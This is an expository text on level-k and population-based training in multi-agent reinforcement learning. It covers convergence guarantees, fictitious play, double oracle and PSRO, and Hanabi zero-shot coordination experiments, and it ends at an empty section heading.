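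The two-firm market also works this way, though deletion never quite finishes. Outputs above 60 are dominated. Once those are deleted, outputs below 30 become dominated, then those above 45, then those below 37.5. These cutoffs are the same numbers that appear on the ladder. With three firms, deletion stops after the first round and leaves every output from 0 to 60, so dominance does not rule out the cycle.

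Potential games provide a second guarantee if the players move in turn. In such a game, when one player changes its action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, so every switch to a better response raises the potential. If the game has finitely many combinations of actions, the switches must eventually stop, and play is then at an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues point out that the market with a linear price is a potential game. If three firms start at 0 and respond one after another, they produce 60, 30 and 15 in the first round, 37.5, 33.8 and 24.4 in the second, and 30.9, 32.3 and 28.4 in the third. Their outputs approach 30, whereas the same firms alternate forever when they respond together.

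In a ladder with more than two players, each new level replaces the policies in all the other seats at once, so the players don't move in turn. With two players, each chain alternates between them, so in a finite potential game each chain reaches an equilibrium, provided that a player who is already best-responding keeps its policy. But the two chains may reach different equilibria. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that this usually happens when both players have many actions and the potential is random. Players who respond simultaneously then end up alternating between two mismatched pairs of actions, each combining one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from another. With enough actions, there is a 99 percent chance that they reach this cycle within about 16 steps.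 A5 and B5 may therefore be a bad match even though A5 and B6 are in equilibrium.

With three or more players, simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues usually reached an equilibrium, and did so more often as the number of actions grew. The three-firm market shows that this doesn't hold for every potential game. Their simulations gave each combination of actions an independent random payoff, whereas every firm in the market responds to the same total.

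Many-player games outside this class can also converge if players sometimes keep their old action instead of responding, which doesn't happen in a standard ladder. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Players who sometimes keep their old action reach such an equilibrium in all but a small share of these games, and that share shrinks exponentially as players are added.

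The third guarantee applies when the best-response rule is a contraction, meaning that for some number c below 1, the best responses to any two policies are at most c times as far apart as the policies. The equilibrium is then unique, and each level is at most c times as far from it as the level before. The two-firm market is a contraction with c = 1/2, so the distance from the equilibrium of 40 halves at each level, from 40 at level 0 to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 at levels 1 to 4.

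*On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria* (2017) proves that, under a contraction, players can converge to the unique equilibrium even when they compute their responses inexactly. If the errors never shrink but every learner stays within e of its best response, the ladder's distance from equilibrium eventually falls to about e/(1−c) or less. For two firms that miss by at most 1 unit, this bound is 2 units.

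### How often random games cycle

Few designers can prove that their game meets one of these conditions. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) estimates how common cycles are by drawing the payoffs of two-player games at random. The players take turns, each playing the best response to the other's last action. This process is the same as a single chain in a two-role ladder, and it ends either at a fixed point, which is an equilibrium without randomisation, or in a cycle.

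When each player has 30 actions and the two players' payoffs are unrelated, 84 percent of games contain at least one cycle. Some 36 percent have no fixed point at all, 48 percent have both cycles and fixed points, and 16 percent have only fixed points. In a game with both, the outcome depends on where play starts. Pangallo and colleagues approximate the chance of ending in a cycle by a simple ratio:

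F = C / (C + n₁)

Here C is the number of each player's actions that belong to cycles, and n₁ is the number of fixed points. A game with one fixed point and one cycle in which each player uses two actions has F = 2/3. F averages 0.70 over games with 30 actions.

Competition makes cycles more common. With only 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, so that what is good for one is usually bad for the other, just 2.7 percent of games have no cycles. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, give exact formulas for the average number of equilibria without randomisation at the two extremes. In a random zero-sum game with n actions per player, the average is (n!)²/(2n−1)!, so about one game in 9,200 has such an equilibrium when n = 10. If the players instead have the same payoffs, the average is n²/(2n−1),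 or about 5.3 for n = 10, and every chain ends at one of these equilibria.

The chance that a single-role ladder settles is also easy to calculate for a symmetric two-player game with random payoffs. Each action's best response is equally likely to be any of the n actions. A ladder that starts from a fixed action settles if it reaches an action that is its own best response before it repeats an earlier one, which has probability

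(1/n) [1 + (n−1)/n + (n−1)(n−2)/n² + …]

This is 37 percent for 10 actions and 12 percent for 100.

Pangallo and colleagues also tested whether cycles matter for more gradual learning. They simulated six learning rules, including a simple form of reinforcement learning, on 1,000 random games with 20 actions and 100 starting points each. The share of cycles in a game predicted how often the rules failed to converge, with an R² above 0.75 for every rule. It overestimated how often reinforcement learning and fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of all past moves, failed to converge. Fictitious play can converge to equilibria in which players randomise, which a chain of fixed actions cannot reach.

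The payoffs in real games aren't random, because people design the games. Chess has an equilibrium without randomisation, as does any finite game in which players take turns and see everything. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that human-designed games may be untypical, but ask why they would be. Given their numbers, a designer who expects a competitive ladder to settle should have to justify that expectation, even though the numbers don't give the odds for a particular traffic or pursuit game.

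### Using the next level as a test

A ladder provides a measure of its own distance from equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player game, the gain of level k+1 against level k is

gₖ = J(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) − J(πₖ, πₖ)

where πₖ is the level-k policy. The first term is the reward of level k+1 against level k, and the second is what level k earns against itself. If level k+1 is an exact best response, gₖ is the most that any player could gain by abandoning level k while the other keeps using it. It is zero exactly when level k is an equilibrium policy. In a zero-sum game both players could gain this amount, so the exploitability of the pair is 2gₖ. With more players, the same test applies if level k occupies all the other seats.

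In the payoff table for a ladder, gₖ is the cell just below the diagonal minus the diagonal cell above it. In the rock-paper-scissors ladder that starts from the rock-heavy policy, the gains against levels 0, 1 and 2 are 1/4, 1 and 1, so levels 1 and 2 are each four times as exploitable as the starting policy. In the two-firm market, the gains against levels 0 to 3 are 3,600, 900, 225 and 56.25, falling by three quarters each time. In the three-firm market, the gain stays at 3,600.

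The gain measures how exploitable level k is, but it doesn't measure the strength of level k+1. For example, "always paper" gains 1 against "always rock" but is just as exploitable. In a zero-sum game with two roles, the test also needs both chains, because the exploitability of A2 and B2 is the reward A3 earns against B2 minus the reward A2 earns against B3.

A level-(k+1) learner, like any trained exploiter, may miss a better response, so the measured gain is only a lower bound, apart from chance variation in the test games. Suppose a learner trained against "always rock" throws paper half the time and rock the other half. It earns 0.5 a round instead of 1, so the test gives an exploitability of 1 when the true value is 2. If the learner starts from a copy of level k and fails to improve, the measured gain is zero and the policy repeats, just as it would at an equilibrium. Training several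 learners from different starting points and using the largest gain gives a tighter lower bound.

Computing an exact best response in a game with hidden information requires searching the entire tree of possible moves, which is impractical in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues therefore trained a best response using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimate converged to the exact value. In large games, the trained opponent learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero, a method that produces very strong board game players.

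### Situations that never come up in training

In a game with several moves, a policy has to specify actions for situations that its training opponent may never bring about. A mistake that reduces the reward by c in a situation that arises with probability p lowers the expected reward by p × c. If p is zero, the mistake doesn't change the expected reward, so a best response can take any action there.

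Schipper and Zhou analyse a game in which player 1 first either stays out, for a sure reward of 3, or goes in. If player 1 goes in, both players choose B or S at the same time. They want to match, but player 1 prefers matching on B and player 2 on S. Against a player 2 who chooses at random, going in and choosing B earns player 1 an average of 2.5, so the level-1 player 1 stays out. A level-2 player 2 who trains against this policy never gets to move, so both B and S are best responses. The level-3 player 1 then has to respond to a choice that training did not influence, and should go in if that choice happens to be B but stay out if it happens to be S.

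Schipper and Zhou fill this gap with a rule they call strong level-k thinking. Players who reach an unexpected situation assume that the opponent is at the highest level below their own that could have led there, or at level 0 if none could. Under this rule, player 2 assumes that player 1 plays randomly and therefore chooses S, so player 1 stays out at every level. Schipper and Zhou compare this with backward level-k thinking, which starts from the same level 0 but has players expect level-(k−1) behaviour from every situation onwards, even if a level-(k−1) player would never have reached it. Under this second rule, the level-1 player 1 would have chosen B after going in, so the level-2 player 2 also chooses B, and the level-3 player 1 goes in.

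Ordinary level-below training follows neither rule. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* comes close to the backward version because it uses value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state, whether or not play would lead there. Value iteration requires a game small enough to list all the states. A learner that improves through play gets no data about states its opponent avoids, however much it varies its own actions.

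A higher level can also lack a skill that the level below had. If staying out pays 2 instead of 3, the level-1 player 1 goes in and chooses B, so the level-2 player 2 learns to answer B. But the level-2 player 1 stays out because it trained against a level-1 player 2 that chooses S. The level-3 player 2 therefore gets no practice. It might keep the right answer if it starts as a copy of level 2, but if it starts from scratch, its choice depends on chance.

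Situations that a policy never meets in training can even undo convergence. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and each would rather stop now than have the other stop next. In the four-move version that Schipper and Zhou analyse, higher levels stop earlier, and the level-4 player 1 stops at the first move, as in equilibrium. A level-5 player 2 trained against this policy never gets a turn, so its choice there is untrained. If it happens to continue, the level-6 player 1 will do better by continuing at the first move, and play will no longer match the equilibrium outcome.

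The fixed-point argument doesn't guarantee good performance against other policies, because a Nash equilibrium only requires each policy to be a best response to the others in that equilibrium. For example, a driving policy that never cuts in could be a best response to itself and still react badly to a car that does.

Noise in the frozen policies gives the learner some practice in situations that would not otherwise arise. Schipper and Zhou mention a 2012 study of centipede games by Kawagoe and Takizawa, who assumed enough noise to make every part of the game reachable. Such practice may still be rare. If an opponent departs from its usual action with probability 0.1 at each move, a situation that requires three particular departures arises in at most one game in a thousand.

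## What theory says about answering all lower levels

Level-below training doesn't reward a learner for continuing to beat policies more than one level down, so in rock-paper-scissors level 2 loses to level 0. A designer can avoid this by training each learner against all the saved policies, but then has to choose how often each one appears. The simplest choice is to use every policy equally often. Theorists have also studied this choice the longest, because George Brown suggested it in 1949 as a way of solving games.

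### One procedure with different weights

Only one step of the procedure changes. Before each training game, the program draws a level h with probability wₖ(h) and puts that policy in the opponent's seat. The level-k learner therefore maximises

wₖ(0) J(π, π₀) + wₖ(1) J(π, π₁) + … + wₖ(k−1) J(π, πₖ₋₁)

where πₕ is the level-h policy and the weights sum to 1. At level 4, three common choices are:

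| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal weights (fictitious play) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Poisson weights, mean 1.5 (cognitive hierarchy) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The double oracle scheme has no fixed row in this table because its weights depend on how the saved policies perform against each other. The weights come from an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each player may only pick a policy from the library.

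The weights stay fixed during training, so the learner still has a stable environment, but it doesn't know which opponent it has drawn. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, it can only choose the sign that does best on average. In a longer game, a learner with memory can use the opponent's first moves to infer which level it is probably facing and adjust. A learner that always meets the same level gets no practice at this.

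In a game with two roles, all-levels training also joins the two chains. A3 trains against B0, B1 and B2, and B2 has trained against A0 and A1. Training one level-3 pursuer therefore takes four runs instead of three. From level 2 upwards, training one level-k policy takes 2k − 2 runs instead of k.

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put all these schemes into one algorithm, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any method that returns a best response, or something close to one. The algorithm works as follows:

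1. Give each player a starting policy, such as random play, and estimate the payoffs by simulation.
2. Use a rule called a meta-strategy solver to turn the payoff table into a mixture over each player's saved policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from their mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the library, simulate the missing pairings and go back to step 2.

Lanctot and colleagues write each mixture as a list of weights, one for each saved policy and the last for the policy still in training. The list (0, …, 0, 1, 0) puts all the weight on the newest saved policy, which is level-below training. With K saved policies, (1/K, …, 1/K, 0) is fictitious play. The list (0, …, 0, 1) puts all the weight on the policy still in training, which is independent reinforcement learning, where no policy is frozen and the learners adapt to each other. If the solver computes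 a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table, the algorithm is double oracle. Poisson weights also fit this scheme, with a solver that ignores the payoffs.

Level-below, equal and Poisson weights ignore the payoffs, so they don't need a payoff table. This saves work because the full table has Kⁿ cells for n players with K policies each. With ten policies each, two players need 100 cells and five need 100,000. Lanctot and colleagues also designed a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and estimates the mixtures during training, without storing the table. They named it "deep cognitive hierarchies" after the model of Camerer and colleagues, but its weights don't follow a Poisson distribution.

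### Fictitious play in zero-sum games

With equal weights, each new level corresponds to one round of fictitious play. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the exploitability of the players' average play falls to zero as the rounds go on. This holds whatever the players choose first and however they break ties.

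Her proof follows the total payoff that each action would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far. The best response is the action with the highest total. Consider a long stretch of rounds:

- If every action becomes a best response at some point in the stretch, the totals must end close together, because each round changes them only by a limited amount. The players' averages are then nearly in equilibrium.
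- If some action never becomes a best response, the players might as well be playing a smaller game without that action. If the theorem holds for the smaller game, the stretch adds little to the distance from equilibrium.

The theorem is obvious when each player has one action, so it follows for larger games step by step.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors. If level 0 throws rock, levels 1 to 3 throw paper, levels 4 to 8 scissors, levels 9 to 15 rock and levels 16 to 24 paper. Each run is two levels longer than the last. After 36 policies, the library holds 8 rocks, 12 papers and 16 scissors. Against a policy drawn at random from it, rock does best and averages (16 − 12)/36, or 0.11 a round. After 900 policies, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and rock averages only 0.022.

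The average of the levels therefore approaches equilibrium, but the top level never does. Level 899 always throws scissors and loses every round to rock, so it is exactly as exploitable as level 0. To benefit from Robinson's theorem, a designer has to keep the whole library and draw a policy from it at the start of each game. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) shows how to modify fictitious play, in games where the averages already converge, to meet the stronger requirement that the strategies used in each period converge too.

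Even the average may keep moving. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies zero-sum games with many equilibria, such as this one (the numbers are the row player's rewards):

| | Left | Right | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

At equilibrium the column player always passes, and the row player can choose Up with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proves that in games of this kind, if the row player starts with no history, its average gets ever closer to the set of equilibria but never settles on one. A designer should therefore stop when exploitability is low enough, rather than wait for the mixture to stop changing.

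### How many levels fictitious play needs

Robinson's argument gives only a weak bound on how fast play converges. For players with m and n actions, the exploitability after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the exploitability could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2), which would mean that halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds. The rock-paper-scissors sequence fits this rate. Daskalakis and Pan found the first exception in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it depends on breaking ties in the most harmful way. Wang removed that condition with a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and where fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3).

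In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) show that no single exponent works for all zero-sum games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions in which exploitability falls at a rate of t^(−1/k). They checked the proof by computer. Halving the exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds in their 20-action game and 256 times as many in their 76-action game.

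Convergence is slow because the averages move in whole steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes a 1998 result that a continuous-time version, in which the averages move smoothly, converges at a rate of 1/t.

Mathematicians designed these games to make convergence slow, and ordinary games may converge faster. But even Karlin's rate takes a lot of compute when each step is a reinforcement learning run. In rock-paper-scissors, the first nine policies are one rock, three papers and five scissors, and rock still earns an average of 0.22 per game against them.

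### Fictitious play in other games

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that average play also converges to an equilibrium in potential games, with any number of players. These include games in which all players receive the same reward. But convergence can take extremely long, as Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, show with a family of two-player games. In this six-action example, each cell gives the reward that both players receive, and empty cells are worth 0:

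| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| Row 2 | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| Row 3 | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| Row 4 | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| Row 5 | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | | | | | |

Suppose the players start at row 6 and column 1, a cell worth 1. The best response to column 1 is row 1, the best response to row 1 is column 6, and so on along a spiral that ends at the cell worth 11. In level-below training, each chain moves one step along the spiral per level, so A10 and B10 play the best pair.

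In fictitious play, a player switches only when the new action's total payoff catches up with the old one's, which keeps growing in the meantime. Each wait is therefore several times longer than the last. If ties go to the new action, the players first choose the best pair of actions after about 2.5 million rounds. Panageas and colleagues prove that the delay grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, find that it grows even faster with the number of players, even when each player has only two actions.

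In some games the average never converges. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, published the classic counterexample in 1964 (row player's rewards first):

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to use each action a third of the time. If they start at row 1 and column 1, the column player eventually moves to column 3, the row player follows to row 3, the column player moves to column 2, and so on around a loop of six cells. In rock-paper-scissors, each run of identical rounds is only two rounds longer than the one before, so each run affects the average less and less. In this game, each run eventually becomes about 47 percent longer than the one before, so every run shifts the average by a large amount, and the average circles the equilibrium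 without approaching it. At one corner of the loop, the row player's average is 13 percent row 1, 59 percent row 2 and 28 percent row 3.

Shapley suggested that a game needs elements of both coordination and competition for fictitious play to fail. In his example, the players compete for a reward, but both want to avoid the three cells where neither gets it. Fictitious play never enters those cells. The players' combined reward is therefore 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 at equilibrium, so they earn more in this game by failing to converge.

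### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle for a robot that has to cross a room without being seen by sensors an adversary has hidden. Neither side can list all its options. With 100 possible positions, two sensors can be placed in 4,950 ways, and the robot has far more paths. But finding a good path against a known mixture of placements is easy.

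Each side starts with a few options. The algorithm solves the game restricted to those options, finds each side's best response in the full game to the other's equilibrium mixture, and adds it to that side's options. If neither response improves on the restricted equilibrium, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, and the algorithm stops. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs of the two best responses give an upper and a lower bound on the game's value, so the designer can also stop early with a known bound on the error.

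In a finite game, double oracle eventually stops, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy and there are finitely many deterministic policies. Starting from "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors, it first adds paper. Paper is the better choice in the restricted game of rock and paper, so the next learner faces only paper and learns scissors. The restricted game is now the full game, and its equilibrium gives each sign a weight of one third. Double oracle thus finds the exact equilibrium after two additions, whereas fictitious play only approaches it. The first addition doesn't reduce exploitability, since "always rock" and "always paper" are equally exploitable.

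In rock-paper-scissors the library has to include every action, and in larger games this can take very many rounds. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the largest number allowed. The best response is never more than one above the highest number in the library, so that highest number rises by at most one per round. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has a short description but more than a million numbers. Level-below training is just as slow here. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice double oracle tends to converge quickly, and that tens or hundreds of rounds give strong play even in very large games.

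The guarantee also depends on the quality of the best responses, because a reinforcement learner may miss an improvement, which makes the algorithm stop too soon. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing term, "resource-bounded" equilibrium, for a result that could not be improved with the available computing power.

Another weakness is that the restricted equilibrium may give some saved policies zero weight, as it did to rock once paper was in the library. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every saved policy a minimum share of the training games. They also criticise fictitious play because its weights don't depend on what the policies do. If the library contains several near-copies of one policy, that policy gets several shares.

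### Why Poisson weights stall

For level-below, equal and Poisson weights, one formula describes how the training mixture changes from one level to the next. If σₖ is the mixture that level k trains against, then

σₖ₊₁ = (1 − aₖ) σₖ + aₖ πₖ

where aₖ is the share given to the newest policy. In level-below training aₖ is always 1. With equal weights it is 1/(k+1), which shrinks, but so slowly that the sum of all the shares is infinite. The mixture can therefore move as far as it needs to. With Poisson weights and a mean of 1.5, the shares of levels 1 to 5 when they first appear are 60, 31, 13, 5 and 1.4 percent. Their sum is finite, so the mixture can only move a limited distance before it effectively stops.

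Level 0 keeps at least e^(−1.5), or about 22 percent, of the weight in the mixture, however many levels are added. Levels 5 and above together never get more than 1.9 percent. Once the mixture has almost stopped changing, each learner faces nearly the same problem as the one before and learns nearly the same policy.

This answer need not be an equilibrium, because it is a best response to the mixture, not to itself. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 always throws rock, level 1 throws paper. Level 2 faces 40 percent rock and 60 percent paper. Paper earns 0.4 against that mixture and scissors 0.2, so level 2 also throws paper. Level 3 faces 28 percent rock and 72 percent paper, so it switches to scissors, as does every higher level. The mixture settles at about 22 percent rock, 59 percent paper and 19 percent scissors, against which scissors earns 0.36 a round. But scissors loses every round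 to rock, which is already in the library as level 0.

A higher mean only changes where the levels settle on a single action. With a mean of 3, successive levels play paper, scissors, scissors and rock, and all higher levels play rock.

Camerer and colleagues chose these weights to describe people who stop reasoning after a few steps, so stalling is not a flaw in their model. Stalling does matter to a designer who expects more levels to produce a stronger policy.

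A designer could also fix the newest policy's share at, for example, 20 percent. Each older policy's share would then shrink by a fifth at every level, so the mixture would neither stall nor keep old policies at full weight. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) offers some support for forgetting. It shows that fictitious play can fail in certain coordination games, but that players learn to coordinate if they eventually forget old moves and sometimes act at random. Forgetting is a drawback in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the latest pure action always keeps 20 percent of the weight, so the mixture can't settle at the equilibrium.

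### The same ladders in small games

The table gives levels 1 to 5 for five games, using Poisson weights with mean 1.5. The calculations assume that each opponent's level is drawn independently and that double oracle uses an equilibrium in which all players have the same mixture. For rock-paper-scissors under equal weights, they also assume that ties go to the current sign until another sign does strictly better.

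| Game, level 0 and equilibrium | Level-below | Equal weights | Poisson weights | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, from 50 to 0 | 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9, 6.6 | 33.3, 27.8, 24.7, 22.6, 21.1 | 33.3, 26.7, 23.9, 22.8, 22.5 | 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9, 6.6 |
| Two firms, from 0 to 40 | 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.3 | 60, 45, 42.5, 41.6, 41.1 | 60, 42, 41.1, 40.9, 40.8 | 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.3 |
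| Three firms, from 0 to 30 | 60, 0, 60, 0, 60 | 60, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 60, 24, 27.7, 28.3, 28.5 | 60, 30, then stops |
| Four firms, from 0 to 24 | 60, 0, 60, 0, 60 | 60, 15, 22.5, 23.4, 23.7 | 60, 6, 20.0, 21.3, 21.6 | 60, 30, 15, 22.5, 26.3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, from rock to a third each | paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors | paper, paper, paper, scissors, scissors | paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors | paper, scissors, then stops |

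In the guessing game, averaging over the lower levels gives worse results. Level-below training gets the guess below 1 in 10 levels. With equal weights, level 100 guesses 7.9, and guesses don't fall below 1 until about level 50,000, because the average always includes the high early guesses. With Poisson weights, guesses stall near 22.3. If a whole crowd guessed 22.3, the best guess would be 14.9.

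In the markets with three and four firms, averaging stops the cycle. Level-below training fails there because every competitor makes the same correction at once. With equal weights, the correction affects only one of the k + 1 policies in the next mixture. If no firm's output hits zero, adding level k multiplies the average's distance from equilibrium by

1 − (n+1) / (2(k+1))

where n is the number of firms. For any n, this factor lies between 0 and 1 once k is large enough, so the distance shrinks. With three firms, it is exactly zero at k = 1, which is why level 2 produces 30 straight away.

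The same formula explains why averaging slows convergence in the two-firm market. The factor approaches 1 as k grows, whereas level-below training halves the distance at each level. At level 10, a firm trained with equal weights is still 0.37 units from the equilibrium output, compared with 0.04 for level-below training.

Poisson weights also stop the cycle in the three-firm market, where the stalled policy is only slightly exploitable. Output settles near 28.6, and a firm that best-responded to two competitors producing that amount would raise its profit by about 8, compared with an equilibrium profit of 900. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the stalled policy is as exploitable as any policy can be.

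## Training experiments in cooperative games

A reinforcement learner finds its best response by practicing with partners, and it may pick up their quirks. Cui, Hu, Pineda and Foerster studied this problem in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* and compared level-below with all-levels training under otherwise similar conditions.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which all players share one score. Players therefore cannot exploit each other, and exploitability is not a useful measure. Researchers instead measure how well an agent performs with partners it has never played with.

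### Private conventions

Players in Hanabi hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. Together they build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint shows the partner all of their cards of one colour or one number. Each hint uses a token, which the players can recover by discarding. The team loses a life when someone plays a card out of order, and a team that loses three lives usually scores zero for the whole game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this scarcity of hints leads players to use implicit conventions, which let a hint convey more than its literal meaning.

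Two learners that train together can invent such conventions by trial and error, but another pair will probably invent different ones. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play with the same algorithm, varying only the network design and the random seed, which determines the chance events in training. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

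Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate runs match only a ninth of the time, so their average reward is 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose reward differs from the rest.

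Level-k training doesn't solve the lever problem. With a level-0 partner who pulls at random, pulling any of nine levers earns an average of 0.1, and pulling the tenth earns 0.09. Level 1 therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily. Level 2 picks the same lever, whether it trains with level 1 alone or with levels 0 and 1 together, and so does every later level.

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training. In Hanabi these parts are the five colours, so a code that relies on a particular colour no longer works. Adding other-play to the self-play algorithm raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The method requires the designer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable.

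### An early attempt at level-k training

Before settling on other-play, Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of level-k training in Hanabi. Level 0 played at random, and each level trained to convergence before the next one started. They ran three seeds of each kind and paired agents of the same level from different seeds, with these average scores:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
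|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-levels | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 2.48 | 2.04 | | | | | |
| Level-below | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 1.71 | 6.14 | 2.08 | 6.28 | 1.82 | 6.87 | 2.05 |

All-levels training was so slow that Hu and colleagues stopped after five levels, which took several days. They attribute this to each learner having to cooperate with a pool of primitive partners. At level 5, the agents scored 7.22 with copies of themselves and 2.04 with agents trained from other seeds, so they too had developed private conventions.

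Level-below training did better at odd levels than at even ones. Hu and colleagues don't explain this, but levels may alternate between learning to use hints and learning to give them, and a team needs both skills. A level-1 agent gains nothing from giving hints to a random partner, though it can learn to use the facts that random hints reveal. A level-2 agent can then learn to give hints to a partner that uses them, but it gets few good hints in return.

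### Training the levels one at a time or all at once

Cui and colleagues trained level-k policies for two-player Hanabi with a recurrent form of Q-learning, in which the network carries information from one turn to the next. Level 0 chose at random among the legal actions, and they trained five levels above it, using five seeds. In the sequential version, they trained each level for 24 hours and then froze it. In the synchronous version, all five levels started with random networks and trained in parallel for 24 hours. Every 50 learning updates, each level sent its current policy to a central server and fetched its partner's latest policy.

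Each level trained for the same time in both versions, but the synchronous ladder was finished in one day instead of five. Cui and colleagues also trained a synchronous cognitive hierarchy. The table gives the average cross-play scores for agents of the same level from different seeds:

| Level | Sequential level-below | Synchronous level-below | Synchronous cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
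| 1 | 3.82 | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 15.67 | 15.79 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 20.67 | 19.51 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 21.05 | 20.57 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 22.14 | 21.42 |

Synchronous training added about five points at level 5 and made the results more consistent. The reported uncertainty fell from 0.98 to 0.12.

Neither ladder shows a gap between self-play and cross-play, the usual sign of private conventions. The sequential level-5 agents scored 16.97 with their own copies and 17.17 with each other. There is no gap because a level-5 agent trains with a level-4 agent, not with itself, so any private convention should show up when it plays with a level-4 agent from another run. The sequential agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 partner they had trained with but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other seeds. The synchronous agents scored 23.47 and 23.16 in the same two pairings.

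Much of the drop in the sequential agents' scores came from games in which the team lost all three lives and therefore all its points. This happened in 0.4 percent of games with the familiar level-4 partner and 19.8 percent with unfamiliar ones. The synchronous agents' rates were 0.4 and 0.6 percent. If the additional failed games would otherwise have scored about 22.8 points each, they account for about 4.4 points of the 5.7-point drop. However, the 19.8 percent figure has an uncertainty of 18 percentage points, so the failure rate must have differed greatly between pairings.

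Cui and colleagues also found that in more than 90 percent of these failures, the agent assigned a positive value to the fatal play and negative values to the safe alternatives, discarding and hinting. These estimates were wrong because the unfamiliar partner had led the agent into situations it had not learned about.

Synchronous training doesn't explain the whole improvement over the 2020 attempt. Even with sequential training, the new level-5 policies scored 17.17 in cross-play, compared with 6.14 for the old ones, and scores no longer went up and down from level to level. The two studies used different networks and training set-ups, so the cause of that 11-point difference is unclear.

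### Why changing partners help

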